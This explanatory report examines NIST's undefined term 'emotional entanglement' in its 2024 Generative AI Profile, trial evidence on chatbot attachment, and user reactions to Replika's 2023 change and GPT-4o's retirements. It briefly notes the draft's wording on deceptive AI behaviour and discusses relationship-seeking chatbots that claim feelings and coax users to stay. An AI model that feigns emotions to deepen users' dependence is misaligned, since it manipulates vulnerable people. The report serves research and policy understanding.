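# "Emotional entanglement": NIST's term for attachment to AI chatbots

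## What NIST wrote, from the April 2024 draft to the final text

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "emotional entanglement" to mean, roughly, a person's emotional involvement with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot or other software that produces text, images or sound. The phrase became part of final federal guidance in July 2024, in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, usually called the Profile. The Profile uses the phrase four times but does not define it.

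NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a general, voluntary guide for organisations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST took advice from a public working group and released a draft of this companion, the Profile, on April 29, 2024. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) asked for comments on the Profile and three other drafts written in response to the same order. NIST's editorial board approved the final version of the Profile on July 25.

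The Profile has two main parts. The first describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier access to knowledge about chemical and nuclear weapons, confidently stated falsehoods (which NIST calls "confabulation"), leaks of private data and copyright infringement. The seventh risk, Human-AI Configuration, covers harms that arise from how people and AI systems interact, including emotional entanglement. The second part consists of tables with a little over 200 suggested actions. Each action is numbered and tagged with the risks it addresses. For instance, GV-1.7-002 is the second action under heading 1.7 of "Govern", one of the framework's four functions, along with Map, Measure and Manage.

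### The four passages

The phrase first appears in the definition of Human-AI Configuration, which covers arrangements or interactions that can lead to a person "inappropriately anthropomorphizing GAI systems" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI) or "experiencing algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement with GAI systems". Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST gave at least a rough meaning for the other terms, but not for emotional entanglement. To anthropomorphize is to attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. Algorithmic aversion is needless avoidance of a system. An expert who avoids a useful system loses its benefits and may deprive others of them. Automation bias is "excessive deference to automated systems", and NIST gave over-reliance as an example.

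Section 2.7, where NIST discusses the risk at more length, has two paragraphs on aversion and over-reliance, followed by one sentence on entanglement. NIST wrote that "there may also be concerns about emotional entanglement between humans and GAI systems" and that this "could lead to negative psychological impacts". It did not name the impacts, users or products it had in mind.

The remaining two passages are in the tables. GV-1.3-001 concerns risk tiers, the levels by which an organisation decides how much oversight a system needs. One of its nine factors is psychological impacts on humans, with anthropomorphization, algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement as the examples. GV-1.7-002 concerns decommissioning, the retirement of a system, which is the only practical situation to which NIST tied the phrase. Most of its factors are routine IT matters, such as how long to keep data, how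 to prevent leaks and which other systems depend on the one being retired. The last is "Users' emotional entanglement with GAI functions".

### From the draft definition to the final one

The April definition of Human-AI Configuration was longer and more mixed than the July one, and the table shows the two side by side. National Law Review's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), a lawyer's summary published the day after the draft, reproduces the April definition.

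| Element | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | "humans and AI systems" | "a human and an AI system" |
| Anthropomorphism | "anthropomorphization" | "the human inappropriately anthropomorphizing GAI systems" |
| Aversion, bias, over-reliance | Present | Present, as things the human experiences |
| Misaligned goals | "misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Absent |
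| Deception by the system | "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" | Absent |
| Misuse by people | "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans" | Absent |
| Emotional entanglement | "between humans and GAI systems" | "with GAI systems", as something the human experiences |

The draft list combined faults in the machine, bad conduct by people and users' states of mind. In the final text, NIST kept only users' states of mind under Human-AI Configuration. Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST still warned in the section on confabulation that a language model could falsely claim to be human, and it still mentioned abuse and misuse in its general remarks on where risks come from.

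The April wording, "between humans and GAI systems", could describe a two-sided relation. In the July text a human experiences entanglement "with" a system, so only the human's emotions are in question. This is safer because it takes no position on whether a chatbot can feel anything. The change also has a drawback. A chatbot that pretends to have feelings is an obvious way for attachment to begin, and the April definition covered both attachment and deceptive behaviour by the system. The July definition describes what goes on in the user and covers the system's conduct only through the general words "arrangements" and "interactions".

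Little can be concluded from this change. Section 2.7 of the final text still has "between humans and GAI systems", the wording of the draft definition, and NIST gives no reason there for the revision. An editor could have made the same change just to make the definition shorter and more orderly.

### Earlier wording and the question of origin

The April draft was probably not the first. In response to an earlier NIST request for information under Executive Order 14110, a commenter, Bich Thuy Le, submitted a copy of a set of suggested actions for the Govern function with added notes. Every page of the underlying text is marked "DRAFT", and it has no date or named author. One of its actions is to report powerful foundation models under the Defense Production Act, a requirement of the executive order, so this version probably dates from after October 2023.

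The term "emotional entanglement" appears five times in the draft that Le annotated. The passages on psychological impacts in GV-1.3-001 and the decommissioning factor in GV-1.7-002 reached the final Profile almost unchanged. Two others concerned company policy. One listed "Emotional entanglement of users with GAI systems" among the risks for which organisations should update their procedures, and the other was a checklist question about whether they had done so. The fifth, under Govern 3.2 on roles and oversight, included "Decreasing risks of emotional entanglement between users and GAI systems" among the purposes for which organisations should consider adjusting staff roles.

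Losing that last item changes the most, because it is the only passage in either text that makes reducing entanglement a goal. The corresponding action in the final Profile, GV-3.2-002, keeps content moderation, engineering and incident response from the same list but has nothing on entanglement. In the final text, NIST therefore advises considering entanglement when rating or retiring a system, but gives no advice to prevent it in between. NIST may have cut the item simply to shorten the document. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* (2024) put the April draft at more than 400 possible actions, about twice as many as NIST finally published.

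The early draft also had explanatory notes beside the actions, and the note on decommissioning comes closer to a definition than anything in the final Profile. In the copy that Le annotated, it reads, "Humans may develop emotional or other dependencies on GAI systems." This suggests that whoever drafted the decommissioning action had dependence in mind and considered emotional dependence one of several kinds. The note does not establish NIST's official meaning, because NIST did not publish it as guidance and its author is unknown.

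It has not been established who coined the phrase or brought it into NIST's drafting. The final Profile credits the public working group and eight NIST staff members and guest researchers, but does not attribute particular passages to anyone. The public comments don't settle the question either. None of the notes that Le added discusses emotional entanglement; they cover topics such as data lineage, audits and model drift. The list of submissions on the April draft that NIST (2024) posted has 82 entries. It includes OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Kaiser Permanente and a group of state attorneys general, but no maker of a dedicated companion chatbot and no association of psychologists or psychiatrists. One listed commenter, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the scheme as a whole. EPIC (2024) wanted NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general AI risks in the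 existing framework, and to draw on EPIC's own typologies of harm.

### Where the final text is at odds with itself

In the introduction to the twelve risks, NIST wrote that it was focusing on those with "an existing empirical evidence base" and leaving out speculative ones. The sentence on emotional entanglement fits that description poorly. It is hedged with "may" and "could", NIST reported no finding to support it, and the only source linked to it appears to be one study of Replika, a companion chatbot. NIST also hedged its section on chemical and biological weapons, which begins "In the future, GAI may enable" and admits that some of the capabilities are beyond existing tools, but it cited several studies there and reported what they had found. The Profile also mentions studies in which users disclosed mental health problems to chatbots and reacted badly to unhelpful answers, but NIST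 put these under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content and did not connect them to attachment.

The text is also unclear about whether entanglement is a harm or a cause of one. Section 2.7 says it "could lead to" psychological impacts, while GV-1.3-001 lists it as an example of a psychological impact. A company that adopts the first view would look for distress or isolation among attached users and might leave a contented user alone. Under the second view, the company would count the attachment itself when setting the risk tier.

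All three psychological impacts in GV-1.3-001 come from the definition of Human-AI Configuration, but the action's six risk tags don't include that one. Of the more than fifty actions that do, only GV-1.7-002 mentions emotional entanglement. Anyone who sorts the tables by that tag will therefore find NIST's advice on emotional entanglement when retiring a system, but miss its advice on considering it when rating one. The missing tag seems most likely to be an oversight.

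In footnote 5, NIST sorted the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and effects on society, and it put Human-AI Configuration under "Misuse by humans (or malicious use)". But a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot is not misusing it in any ordinary sense, and on the same page NIST distinguished risks that come from abuse and misuse from others that "result from interactions between a human and an AI system". The grouping fits the April draft better, because the definition still included misuse then, and it may be left over from that version. Nothing else in the Profile depends on the grouping. NIST presented it as only one possible scheme, derived in part from a British-sponsored scientific report, and noted that some risks cut across the groups.

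NIST also wrote no specific task for measuring emotional entanglement. For anthropomorphism there is MS-2.5-004, under which organisations record human images, mentions of human feelings and similar features in a system's interface. Emotional entanglement would be harder to record because the evidence lies with the user, not on the screen. Some broader actions could be stretched to cover it, such as MP-3.4-005, on tracking the outcomes of "human-GAI configurations" over time, and MS-1.1-009, on documenting risks that resist quantitative measurement and explaining why they do. An organisation using either would first have to decide what to look for.

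NIST wrote little about emotional entanglement because the working group confined itself to four other subjects: governance, the provenance of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledged that the suggested actions mainly address those four.

### An early reading from Stanford

NIST did not define the term, so the first commentators supplied their own definitions. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI*, a short note from May 2024, discusses the April draft and takes the phrase from the decommissioning action. It defines emotional entanglement as "the tendency of humans to develop an emotional attachment to an AI application". Its example is again Replika. Users complained when the developer removed erotic features, because they felt that the company had interfered with a romantic relationship.

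The reading is sensible and close to the unpublished note about emotional dependencies. But it is an interpretation, and the words "which refers to" make it look like a meaning that NIST gave. It also shifts the subject slightly, from a condition a particular user may be in to a tendency of people in general.

The Stanford Law School note also argues that the risk grows with the application's computing power, and that it is easy to overlook in products not sold as companions. Its example is GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which was then new. The second argument is stronger, because it extends the term beyond companion apps without relying on the claim about computing power, for which the note offers no data. A postscript of May 21 discusses a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actor Scarlett Johansson's. It argues that OpenAI chose the voice to make the product more persuasive, and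 that a recognisable voice made emotional entanglement far more likely. The note has no evidence from inside OpenAI about the motive, but it attributes the attachment to the developer's design choices, which NIST's final definition does not emphasise.

### Is the term too vague to apply?

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, but it specified neither the event nor the consequences for emotional entanglement. The term might cover fondness for a chatbot's manner, nightly conversations for comfort, or only a dependence that crowds out other people. Two companies could therefore rate the same product differently and both cite the Profile in support.

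In NIST's defence, the Profile is voluntary. NIST expected organisations to adapt it to their own requirements, resources and tolerance for risk, and noted that not every action applies to everyone. A maker of companion apps can adopt a demanding definition of emotional entanglement, while a bank with a customer-service bot can reasonably spend little time on the question. NIST also promised a glossary of terms for managing generative AI risks, and further revisions as evidence came in, so in July 2024 it was not presenting the vocabulary as complete.

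This is a good defence of the Profile as a prompt for discussion inside one organisation, but a weaker one when an outsider wants to know whether the organisation did anything. Both GV-1.3-001 and GV-1.7-002 begin with "Consider", and a company can consider something undefined without leaving much evidence that it did. Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal weight. The National Law Review article pointed to proposed state legislation under which an AI developer could defend itself by showing that it had followed a recognised risk management framework, and NIST's is among the most frequently cited. Under such a law, a court might have to decide what counts as adequate attention to emotional entanglement, and the Profile would give it very little guidance.

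## How emotional entanglement differs from anthropomorphism and over-reliance

NIST lists anthropomorphism, over-reliance and emotional entanglement side by side. Anthropomorphism is a belief about what the system is, over-reliance is too much trust in what it says, and emotional entanglement, on the most natural reading, is a bond with it. The three often occur together. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may think it cares about them, believe what it tells them and miss it when it is offline. But a person can have any one of these without the other two.

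### Three users of one chatbot

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Dana use the same chatbot. Ruth thinks it has feelings and would be uneasy about insulting it, but she uses it twice a month and wouldn't care if it disappeared. Omar follows its tax advice without checking it, but feels nothing for it. Dana talks to it every evening and would miss it badly, but she knows it is software and has caught enough of its mistakes that she looks up anything important elsewhere.

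| Remedy | Ruth | Omar | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that the chatbot is software and has no feelings | Addresses her belief | Little effect | Tells her nothing new |
| Warnings that its answers may be wrong | No effect | Addresses his trust | She already doubts it |
| Limits on relationship-building design | Some effect, since it would claim fewer feelings | No effect | Addresses her bond |

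The wording of the notice matters even for Ruth. If it says only that she is not talking to a human, she can accept that and still think the machine has feelings. For Dana, design limits might stop the chatbot from saying it missed her or coaxing her to stay when she says good night. These limits would help most before she became attached, and introducing them afterwards might upset her.

One state can still lead to another. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), as its title indicates, links seeing a mind in an AI with finding it companionable, so Ruth may be more likely than Omar to end up like Dana.

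### Does attachment rest on a mistake?

Dana's case counts against the view that people grow attached to chatbots because they misunderstand them. Islam (2026) argues for a version of that view in *The Illusion of Friendship*, which explains to ordinary readers how a language model breaks text into pieces and repeatedly picks a probable next one. Islam hopes this knowledge will loosen their emotional attachment.

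*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), from the US research institute Data & Society, summarises more than a year of conversations with chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. Participants generally knew that they were not talking to a human, but they still found comfort, relief and a place to voice shame or grief that they felt unable to share elsewhere. Oduro therefore doubts that the notices many state laws require are the best way to reduce harm.

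A quick, patient reply can soothe someone who knows it comes from a chatbot, so correcting the belief that the chatbot is a person may not remove the comfort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know they are talking to a computer.

The Data & Society finding weakens Islam's assumption but doesn't refute it. Oduro doesn't give the number of participants or any measure of attachment, and people can find comfort in something without forming a bond with it. Some participants may also have known that the chatbot was not human while believing, like Ruth, that it cared.

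### Do human-like cues cause attachment?

The usual explanation is that human-like cues lead users to treat a chatbot as a social partner and grow attached to it, and that attached users then trust it more and share more with it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) collects several versions of this claim. In one, human-like features simulate a two-way relationship and so encourage unearned trust.

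Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of such cues on 2,028 British adults. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, and confiding in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely warm. They randomly assigned each participant one version, with or without memory of earlier chats, and either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

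On scales of 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, by 6.0 points over the relationship-avoiding ones. They also raised the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points and moved users' view of the chatbot 14.5 points from "tool" towards "friend". Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so these effects are causal. Belief that AI really is conscious also rose, by 4.9 points. But attachment grew even though most participants still didn't believe AI was conscious, which fits Dana better than it fits Islam's account.

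The averages are modest, but the researchers also found that 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional topics.

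*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seems to point the other way. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They measured emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale of 1 to 5. Although a voice is an obvious human-like cue, people who used one ended up slightly less dependent than people who typed, with time spent held constant (coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one).

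The two results are compatible if "human-like" covers both how a chatbot sounds and how it behaves. Fang and colleagues changed how the chatbot sounded, but its wording changed too. Their automated classifiers labelled 47 percent of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, against 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. Kirk and colleagues worked entirely in text and changed how the chatbot behaved towards the user. Attachment may depend more on that behaviour than on a human-sounding voice.

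The voice result is also less certain than random assignment makes it look. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text, so the voice probably affected the time spent. Controlling for that time could therefore distort the estimate of the voice's effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same trial, also reports that dependence was first measured at the end of week one, so any attachment that formed in the first few days counted as part of the starting level.

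### What MS-2.5-004 can record

Both trials are relevant to MS-2.5-004, the action in which NIST suggests recording human-like features of an interface, such as mentions of feelings. Freire and colleagues would call these features anthropomorphic design, which they distinguish from anthropomorphism, the user's interpretation. For example, a smiling face on the screen is anthropomorphic design whether or not Ruth thinks there is a mind behind it.

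A log of such features is still useful, because mentions of feelings were among the cues that Kirk and colleagues varied. But a longer log needn't mean more attachment. In their trial, attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest, which some users may have found off-putting. A company that ranked the versions by their number of human-like cues would have misjudged which one produced the most attachment. To learn about attachment, it would have to ask users, for instance whether they feel sad when a conversation ends, or study what they write.

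### Does attachment raise trust and disclosure?

The evidence for this part is thinner. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot raised self-disclosure by 2.5 points and reliance by 2.7. But they raised attachment and disclosure together, so the trial can't establish that one caused the other. The reliance measure also combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, which sounds like Dana, with acting on its advice, which sounds like Omar. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points between warm and cold versions, so people can evidently become more attached to a chatbot without finding it more useful.

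Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it (a coefficient of 0.13). They asked about trust only at the end, and they present this correlation as a hypothesis for later studies. Trust may encourage attachment, attachment may encourage trust, or both may be more common in people who were already keen on chatbots.

People also confide in chatbots for reasons that have little to do with a bond. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, gave hypothetical scenarios to 354 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional or social support. The option to delete what they had written increased their stated willingness to open up more than any other privacy control. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people who used general chatbots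 for their mental health often called them "nonjudgmental". The paper treats this as a sign of emotional connection that the chatbot's human-like nature promotes, but a person could also call a diary nonjudgmental.

### Loneliness and well-being

Kwesi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 35 studies of conversational agents for mental health, which found moderate-to-large reductions in distress and depression. Some users of companion chatbots also credit them with easing loneliness or suicidal thoughts. But the mental health studies don't settle whether companionship helps, because a program that leads someone through therapeutic exercises may work without any bond.

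The randomized trials of everyday conversation found smaller changes. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI study were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialized slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games without AI for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a follow-up four weeks later, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against the view that companion chatbots are inherently addictive, although people who download one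 because they are lonely may respond differently from people whom researchers pay to try it.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection saw Replika as more human-like, and that those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Both findings are correlations. The impact measure also counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it can't show that anthropomorphism damages relationships.

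Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot improved mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. The two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. A month of emotional conversations left people very slightly worse off emotionally than a month of political ones (0.06 standard deviations). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these results don't show what would have happened without one.

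The most worrying results are correlations involving heavy use. In the MIT and OpenAI study, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human contact. This is a plausible way for harm to occur, but it doesn't establish that companionship is the cause, because fading friendships may lead someone both to turn to a chatbot and to become unhappier.

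### A taxonomy that combines trust and attachment

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, proposed a way to look for attachment in conversations themselves. They call turning to an AI for emotional support "emotional reliance". It becomes "emotional overreliance" when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and, separately, 35 harms to users, their close relationships and their wider social lives.

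Ruth, Omar and Dana could all come under overreliance in the taxonomy. The behaviour "genuine companion" includes attributing feelings to the AI, as Ruth does. "Parasocial trust" means treating its judgement as credible on personal matters, which might include Omar's tax return. Dana's evenings count as "emotional dependence", and saying she was afraid of losing the chatbot would count as "attachment distress". The taxonomy thus merges over-reliance and emotional entanglement, which NIST listed separately, and includes some anthropomorphism.

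The researchers applied it to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, after removing those that were only role-play. Three to five people coded each history message by message, and the researchers kept a label if a majority of coders agreed on it. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2 percent of the histories but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages, and five histories accounted for three-fifths of the messages with such behaviour. Harms appeared in 10.5 percent of the histories.

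The researchers then prompted three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, to detect each behaviour, with up to five messages of context on either side. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' accuracy standard. The models never detected the two rarest, compulsive return and no longer needing to talk to other people.

In these tests, one message in five was a true example, a far higher share than in real use. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of true examples and wrongly flags 5 percent of other messages. About 82 percent of its flags would be correct if one message in five were a true example, but only about 15 percent would be if the share were one in a hundred. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their figures don't indicate precision in real use.

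Even so, real conversations are a much harder test than invented ones. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an earlier detector that made no errors on 30 AI-written dialogues when all five checks had to agree. When a simple majority was enough, it wrongly flagged six of the ten dialogues in which the chatbot was merely flattering. It also flagged one conversation from its opening message alone, in which the user called the chatbot "the only source I trust now". That message is about trust, so it is closer to Omar's case than to Dana's.

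Trust and attachment are worth studying together because they sometimes combined in the donated conversations. One user asked a chatbot for guidance about her boyfriend and said she would hold it responsible if things went badly. The taxonomy also separates behaviour from harm, which improves on NIST's Profile, where it is unclear whether entanglement is a harm or a cause of one. But the separation is incomplete. "Dependency" and "attachment" are also on the list of harms and make up about a fifth of the harms found, so some of the overlap between emotional dependence and harm comes from the definitions.

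The merger also makes the headline figure hard to interpret. The most common behaviour, making up more than a third of all instances, was sharing details of one's private life, which Dana might do with a good friend and Omar with an accountant. Fear of losing the AI, one of the clearest signs of a bond, appeared in only two histories. Accepting a wrong answer about tax is clearly over-reliance, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no equivalent test for emotional support. A company that knew only that a user showed "emotional overreliance" could not tell whether to warn the user about errors or change how the chatbot says good night. The researchers advise against combining the behaviours into a single score, and they built a separate detector for each, so a company could measure them separately.

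## What happens to attached users when a chatbot is changed or shut down

NIST advises organisations to consider "Users' emotional entanglement with GAI functions" when they decommission a system (GV-1.7-002). It does not explain how to find attached users, what a company owes them, or whether changing a chatbot's personality counts as decommissioning.

Under Govern 1.7, the heading above the action, organisations should have procedures for "phasing out" AI systems safely, without adding to the risks or making themselves less trustworthy. A company that took this seriously would ask whether the shutdown itself could hurt people. The phrase "phasing out" also suggests that the shutdown needn't be sudden.

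### Finding attached users and telling them

The type of product is a poor guide to who is attached. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examines a Reddit community of more than 27,000 members. In the community's most popular posts, people tended to find companionship through practical use, without looking for it.

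Usage logs can't reliably show who is attached either, because Dana's evenings may look much like those of someone who writes reports at night. Two other actions in the Profile could help. MG-4.1-003 suggests evaluating sentiment analysis, software that estimates people's feelings from what they write. MS-4.2-005 suggests documenting how the results of structured public feedback affect decisions, including decisions to decommission. NIST didn't mention attachment in either action, but before setting a shutdown date, a company could use them to ask users what they would lose.

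MG-2.4-001 is more concrete about what to tell them. It recommends a communication plan for deactivating a system, covering the reasons, workarounds, the removal of access, alternatives and contact information. For Dana, that might mean a closing date, an explanation, a way to save her conversations and someone to write to. The action doesn't mention distress or saying goodbye, so a company would have to add that itself. NIST also placed the action under a heading about systems whose results are "inconsistent with intended use", so a company retiring a chatbot that works well but costs too much might conclude that the action doesn't apply.

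It is harder to say whether an altered chatbot counts as decommissioned. GV-1.7-002 refers to decommissioning "systems" but to entanglement with "functions", and a function can disappear while the system keeps running. MG-2.4-001 also covers withdrawing a system from one "context of use". An Australian government standard, *Decommission*, is broader and includes "repurposing system components". A narrow reading of NIST's wording would exclude the best-known case, because a company could replace a companion chatbot's whole personality without decommissioning anything.

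### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In early 2023 Luka, the company that makes Replika, removed the chatbot's erotic role-play features. Startup Daily reported at the time that neither Replika nor Luka had responded to users' claims that the features were gone, or to an Italian ruling on the app. Users described grief, and some said their mental health was getting worse. A moderator of an unofficial Reddit community posted a message acknowledging their anger and despair, with links to support, including Reddit's suicide watch. In March, Luka restored the features for people who had joined before February.

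*Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues, 2024), the Replika study linked from NIST's passage on emotional entanglement, concerns this episode. The researchers used dialectical inquiry to find opposing values within the case and to examine how each works against the other. They identified three such conflicts. An AI companion may relieve loneliness while leaving people more alienated ("companionship-alienation irony"). Users want to run their own relationships, but the provider controls the software ("autonomy-control paradox"). What makes the product useful may also make it ethically doubtful ("utility-ethicality dilemma").

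The second conflict is the most relevant to shutting down a chatbot. A user may have spent months shaping a companion that the company can alter in an afternoon. Ciriello and colleagues found that Replika users equated the change with their companion's death and felt betrayed, according to Lai's summary in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). This helps explain the strength of the reaction, but a dialectical study isn't designed to estimate how many of Replika's more than 10 million users felt that way or for how long.

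In a later study, 29 Replika users aged 16 to 72 described their romantic relationships with the chatbot in writing. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reports that some had role-played weddings and pregnancies, and that some had emotional breakdowns when the update changed their partner's behaviour. The sample is small and the users had unusually strong bonds, but their accounts show that a company can cause something like bereavement by changing a chatbot without shutting it down.

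An actual shutdown can be easier for some users. Jaime Banks (2024) studied the closure of Soulmate, another companion app. According to Lai's summary of the results, some users saw their companion as an idea or a body of data and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought of it as bound to the app were more likely to grieve its loss as a permanent death. A file of old conversations and settings might be the most useful thing a company could give the first group, but it would help the second group much less.

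*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the Replika case, among others, to argue that current frameworks for trustworthy AI treat every encounter with AI as the use of a tool. GV-1.7-002 is a small exception because it covers users' emotional entanglement. The paper proposes going well beyond it with a "relational impact assessment", which would examine the relationships that a product creates. A company following GV-1.7-002 might not consider those relationships until it was ready to shut the product down.

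### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. OpenAI removed it for most users on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users protested the removal under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers. This happened within days according to Lai, and within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

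The restored service differed somewhat from the old one. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Someone who had kept GPT-4o for comfort could therefore be moved to another model when they asked for comfort. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but a narrow definition of decommissioning would not cover this change either.

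On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that users had wanted more time to move their work and had liked the model's "conversational style and warmth", and that it had used this feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on more popular models.

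The 0.1 percent figure is good evidence that most people had moved on, but it measures use and is weak evidence about attachment. It is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and those who stayed with an old model for six months after its replacement were probably among the most attached. A company applying GV-1.7-002 would want to know who they were and why they stayed.

In its notice, OpenAI gave usage and better replacements as reasons for the retirement, but not emotional dependence. Elsewhere, as Wu notes, OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. That concern may have influenced the decision. The notice doesn't mention NIST, and Luka changed Replika more than a year before the Profile came out, so neither case is evidence that GV-1.7-002 affected what a company did.

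### What the protesters wanted

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two researchers coded them. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or source of support, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not getting to say goodbye. A third user, who had lost a "partner" in a creative business, complained about the lack of notice.

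Lai also found that posts mentioning the loss of model choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights and consent (28 percent against 15 percent). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", the share was 52 percent. Expressions of grief and attachment did not vary in the same way. Lai interprets this to mean that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a campaign. That is plausible, but 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who write "forced" may simply be more inclined to write about rights.

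*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English reactions. It quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the lost bond and an English-speaking user who complained about the new model's reasoning.

Wu's study is much larger and extends past the final retirement. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or the relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons.

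In 46 percent of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility. Users asked it to restore or keep access in 42 percent, for a fairer transition in about 12 percent, and for compensation or another specific remedy in 1 percent. If these figures are right, a good explanation would have met a more common demand than a refund. It might not have satisfied many of the people who made that demand, since they could still have been left without the model they wanted.

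Neither study can show how typical the protesters were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People who felt relieved or indifferent had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's percentages are also provisional. One person and five AI models had checked the coding of reasons on 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but the coding of demands had not yet been checked in the same way.

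### Notice, choice, transition and support

| | Replika, 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Abrupt update, with no company response at first | Removed when GPT-5 launched | 15 days |
| Choice | None at first | None at first for most users | Newer models with adjustable warmth and tone |
| Transition | Features later restored for earlier users | About six more months for paying users | Some versions still available to developers |
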